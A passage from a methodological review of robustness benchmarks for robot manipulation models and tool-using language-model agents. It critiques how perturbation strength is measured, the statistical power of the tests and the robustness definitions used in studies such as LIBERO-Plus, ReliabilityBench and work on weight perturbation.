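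Because π0.5 succeeded between 0.2 and 0.4 units, where OpenVLA and π0 failed, we know that at least some of the tasks were still possible at those distances. No model succeeded beyond 0.4 units, so we can't tell from the curve whether a better one would.

Other experiments by Zhou and colleagues help explain the failures. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the model still reached for the place where the bottle had usually stood and closed the gripper on air. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. These results support the claim that the model had learned a location, which a displacement curve alone would not have established.

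### An audit of the starting positions

Allada, Bhatia and colleagues report in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, a preprint on engrXiv, that LIBERO itself makes this kind of memorisation easy. The task files for the Object suite allow the target to start anywhere in a 5-by-5-centimetre square, but in the starting states that come with the benchmark, its positions span at most 1.9 centimetres. In six of the ten tasks, the target always starts at the same point. The other three suites use their full declared areas.

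Allada and colleagues tested a controller that has no camera and reaches for the target's average position. On one task it succeeded in 25 of 30 episodes, but in only 10 of 30 when they spread the target's positions over the declared square. The same controller succeeded in all 30 when they gave it the true position at the start, so the new positions were not harder for a controller that knew where to reach. They did not show that any trained model uses this shortcut.

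They also displaced the point that the controller aims for by increasing distances, with ten episodes per level on each of two tasks:

| Displacement | 0 cm | 1 cm | 2 cm | 4 cm | 8 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 3 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Task 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Success falls as the displacement grows. The results at 1 and 2 centimetres do not differ significantly from those at zero displacement, but this does not show that the controller tolerates such errors. The test counts only the episodes whose outcome changed. On task 3, five episodes changed from success to failure at 2 centimetres and none changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of all five changing the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.06, or 0.125 after correction for several comparisons. With only ten episodes, losing half of all successes was therefore not significant.

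Allada and colleagues do not claim a uniform tolerance, meaning a distance within which no outcome would change. The outcome of one episode had already changed at a displacement of 1 centimetre. Each episode also used only one direction of displacement, so a smaller error in another direction might have made it fail.

The paper measures the spread of an object's starting positions by the radius of the smallest circle that contains them all. If the controller tolerates errors up to that radius, aiming for the centre of the circle always works. The largest radius for a target in the Object suite is 1.17 centimetres, and the smallest for a movable target in the other suites is 1.49. Showing that this shortcut works for all the targets in the Object suite and none in the others would require knowing that the tolerance lies between those two values, and test levels at 1 and 2 centimetres are too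 far apart to establish that.

### Reworded requests and broken tools

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tests language-model agents that use software tools to arrange meetings, book flights, handle support requests and place orders. A program checks the final state, for example whether the right passenger has a confirmed flight, so the agent's phrasing doesn't affect the score. The benchmark perturbs both the tools and the wording of the request.

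The strength of a rewording is

ε = Σ wᵢ · 1[edit i applied]

where the indicator is 1 if the program applied edit i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the weight of that edit. At ε = 0.1 the program replaces words with synonyms, and higher levels add other edits, up to 0.3. The contents of the levels differ within the paper. The definition puts paraphrases and corrections in the middle of a request at 0.3, while the experiments include both at 0.2, which was the highest level they tested.

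The number ε measures distance only between lists of edits, not how far the wording has moved or how much harder the request is to understand. Replacing one word with a synonym counts as much as replacing ten. Two edits with equal weights get the same ε even if one adds an irrelevant remark and the other changes the meeting from Tuesday to Wednesday halfway through. The levels are still in a sensible order, since each keeps the edits of the level below and adds more. But 0.2 isn't twice as far from the original as 0.1 in any useful sense, so a slope per unit of ε has no clear meaning. A tester who wants a measurable axis could use a single type of edit and increase its amount, for example by adding one, two, four and eight irrelevant sentences.

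The strength of the tool faults, λ, is easier to interpret because it sets a probability. At λ = 0.2, about 15% to 20% of tool calls fail or return damaged data. The effect on an episode depends on how many calls it makes. At the midpoint of that range, 17.5%, a scheduling task with 2.1 calls would have at least one fault about a third of the time, and a travel task with 5.4 calls about two-thirds of the time. The experiments tested only λ = 0 and λ = 0.2, so there is no degradation curve along this axis.

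The main result is that the success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents fell from 96.9% at ε = 0 to 88.1% at ε = 0.2. Each level had 160 episodes, so the agents succeeded in 155 and 141 of them. If the episodes were independent, the difference would be about three standard errors. But the episodes are the same 20 tasks repeated eight times, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Half the episodes at each level also included tool faults, so 96.9% is not the unperturbed success rate. GPT-4o agents had one more success than Gemini agents at ε = 0.2. Newer models have since replaced both.

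Gupta also concludes that simpler agents are more robust, but the results at ε = 0.2 are compatible with no difference. ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and using tools, succeeded in 90.0% of episodes. Reflexion agents, which also reflect on their failures, succeeded in 86.3%. The difference is three episodes out of 80, and its standard error is about 5 points.

The paper misstates how fast success falls as λ increases. ReAct's success rate fell by 7.5 percentage points (0.075) between λ = 0 and 0.2, which is 0.375 per unit of λ. The paper reports 0.38 per 0.1, which would mean a loss of 76 points over the same range.

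Gupta defines a critical threshold as the point where reliability falls below an acceptable level. Average success at the tested wordings never fell below 85%, so the experiments do not locate a threshold for any acceptable level up to 85%. The summary measure, surface volume, is an integral over ε and λ from 0 to 1, but the experiments tested neither above 0.2.

### Perturbing the agent's weights

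Wang and colleagues tested agents on household tasks and online shopping, and damaged the policy rather than changing the environment. They stored the policy's weights less precisely, added noise to its internal signals, or removed parts of the network. Removing only 20% of the channels in one type of layer nearly eliminated success on WebShop, the shopping benchmark.

The shop is the same at every strength, so the undamaged agent's score provides a flat reference line, and all of the loss comes from the damage to the policy. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since even the best agent that fits into 4 bits per weight may do worse than one with full precision. To find out whether the loss was avoidable, a tester would need an agent trained specifically for 4 bits.

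The 6-bit and 4-bit levels are further apart than they look, because each bit removed halves the number of values a weight can take, from 64 at 6 bits to 16 at 4. All the methods had collapsed on WebShop at 4 bits, so a test at 5 would be the obvious way to compare them and narrow down the failure point.

Wang and colleagues' proofs also use a weak definition of robustness, which a policy can meet while performing badly. A policy counts as robust if, with high probability, its return under a random perturbation is no more than a small amount below its average return under such perturbations. An agent that always fails meets this definition, because its return is always zero and so never falls below its average. The proof that their idealised training procedure leads to robust policies therefore guarantees consistent performance, but not good performance. Their experiments are better evidence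 of how well the policies perform, because they measure success directly.

### Which results locate a failure point

The five studies that leave the policy undamaged compare as follows:

| Study | What strength measures | Basis of the levels | Episodes | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Physical change in the robot's set-up | Designers' choice, starting small | 500 per suite, axis and level | Solvability checks and other models |
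| Fei and colleagues | Number of models that failed | Results of four models | 1,076 to 1,601 tasks per type | Other models |
| Zhou and colleagues | Distance an object moved | Increasing distances | 50 per task | Other models |
| Allada and colleagues | Error in the point the controller aims for | Roughly doubling distances | 10 per task and level | Zero displacement |
| Gupta | Weighted list of edits; probability of a tool fault | Designers' choice | 160 per level of rewording | None |

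LIBERO-RIG best supports a claim about a particular model. Averaged over the four suites, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 78.5% of episodes with 10 degrees of calibration error, 54% with 15 degrees and 14.5% with 25 degrees. It is safer to say that its success rate falls below one half between 10 and 25 degrees than between 15 and 25, because the threshold would be just below 15 if the true rate at 15 degrees were slightly under 50%. The replayed demonstrations and X-VLA's results show that the tasks were still possible at 25 degrees.

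Zhou and colleagues can make a similar claim about OpenVLA and π0, but a reader would first have to convert the units. Allada and colleagues can say that their controller stops working on task 3 by the time the perturbation reaches 4 centimetres. Wang and colleagues can place the collapse on WebShop between 6 and 4 bits.

The difficulty levels in LIBERO-Plus and the values of ε in ReliabilityBench can't support such a statement, no matter how many episodes the experimenters add. Failing at level 4 means failing on tasks that three other models also failed, and an engineer can't convert that into a limit on how far a camera may move.
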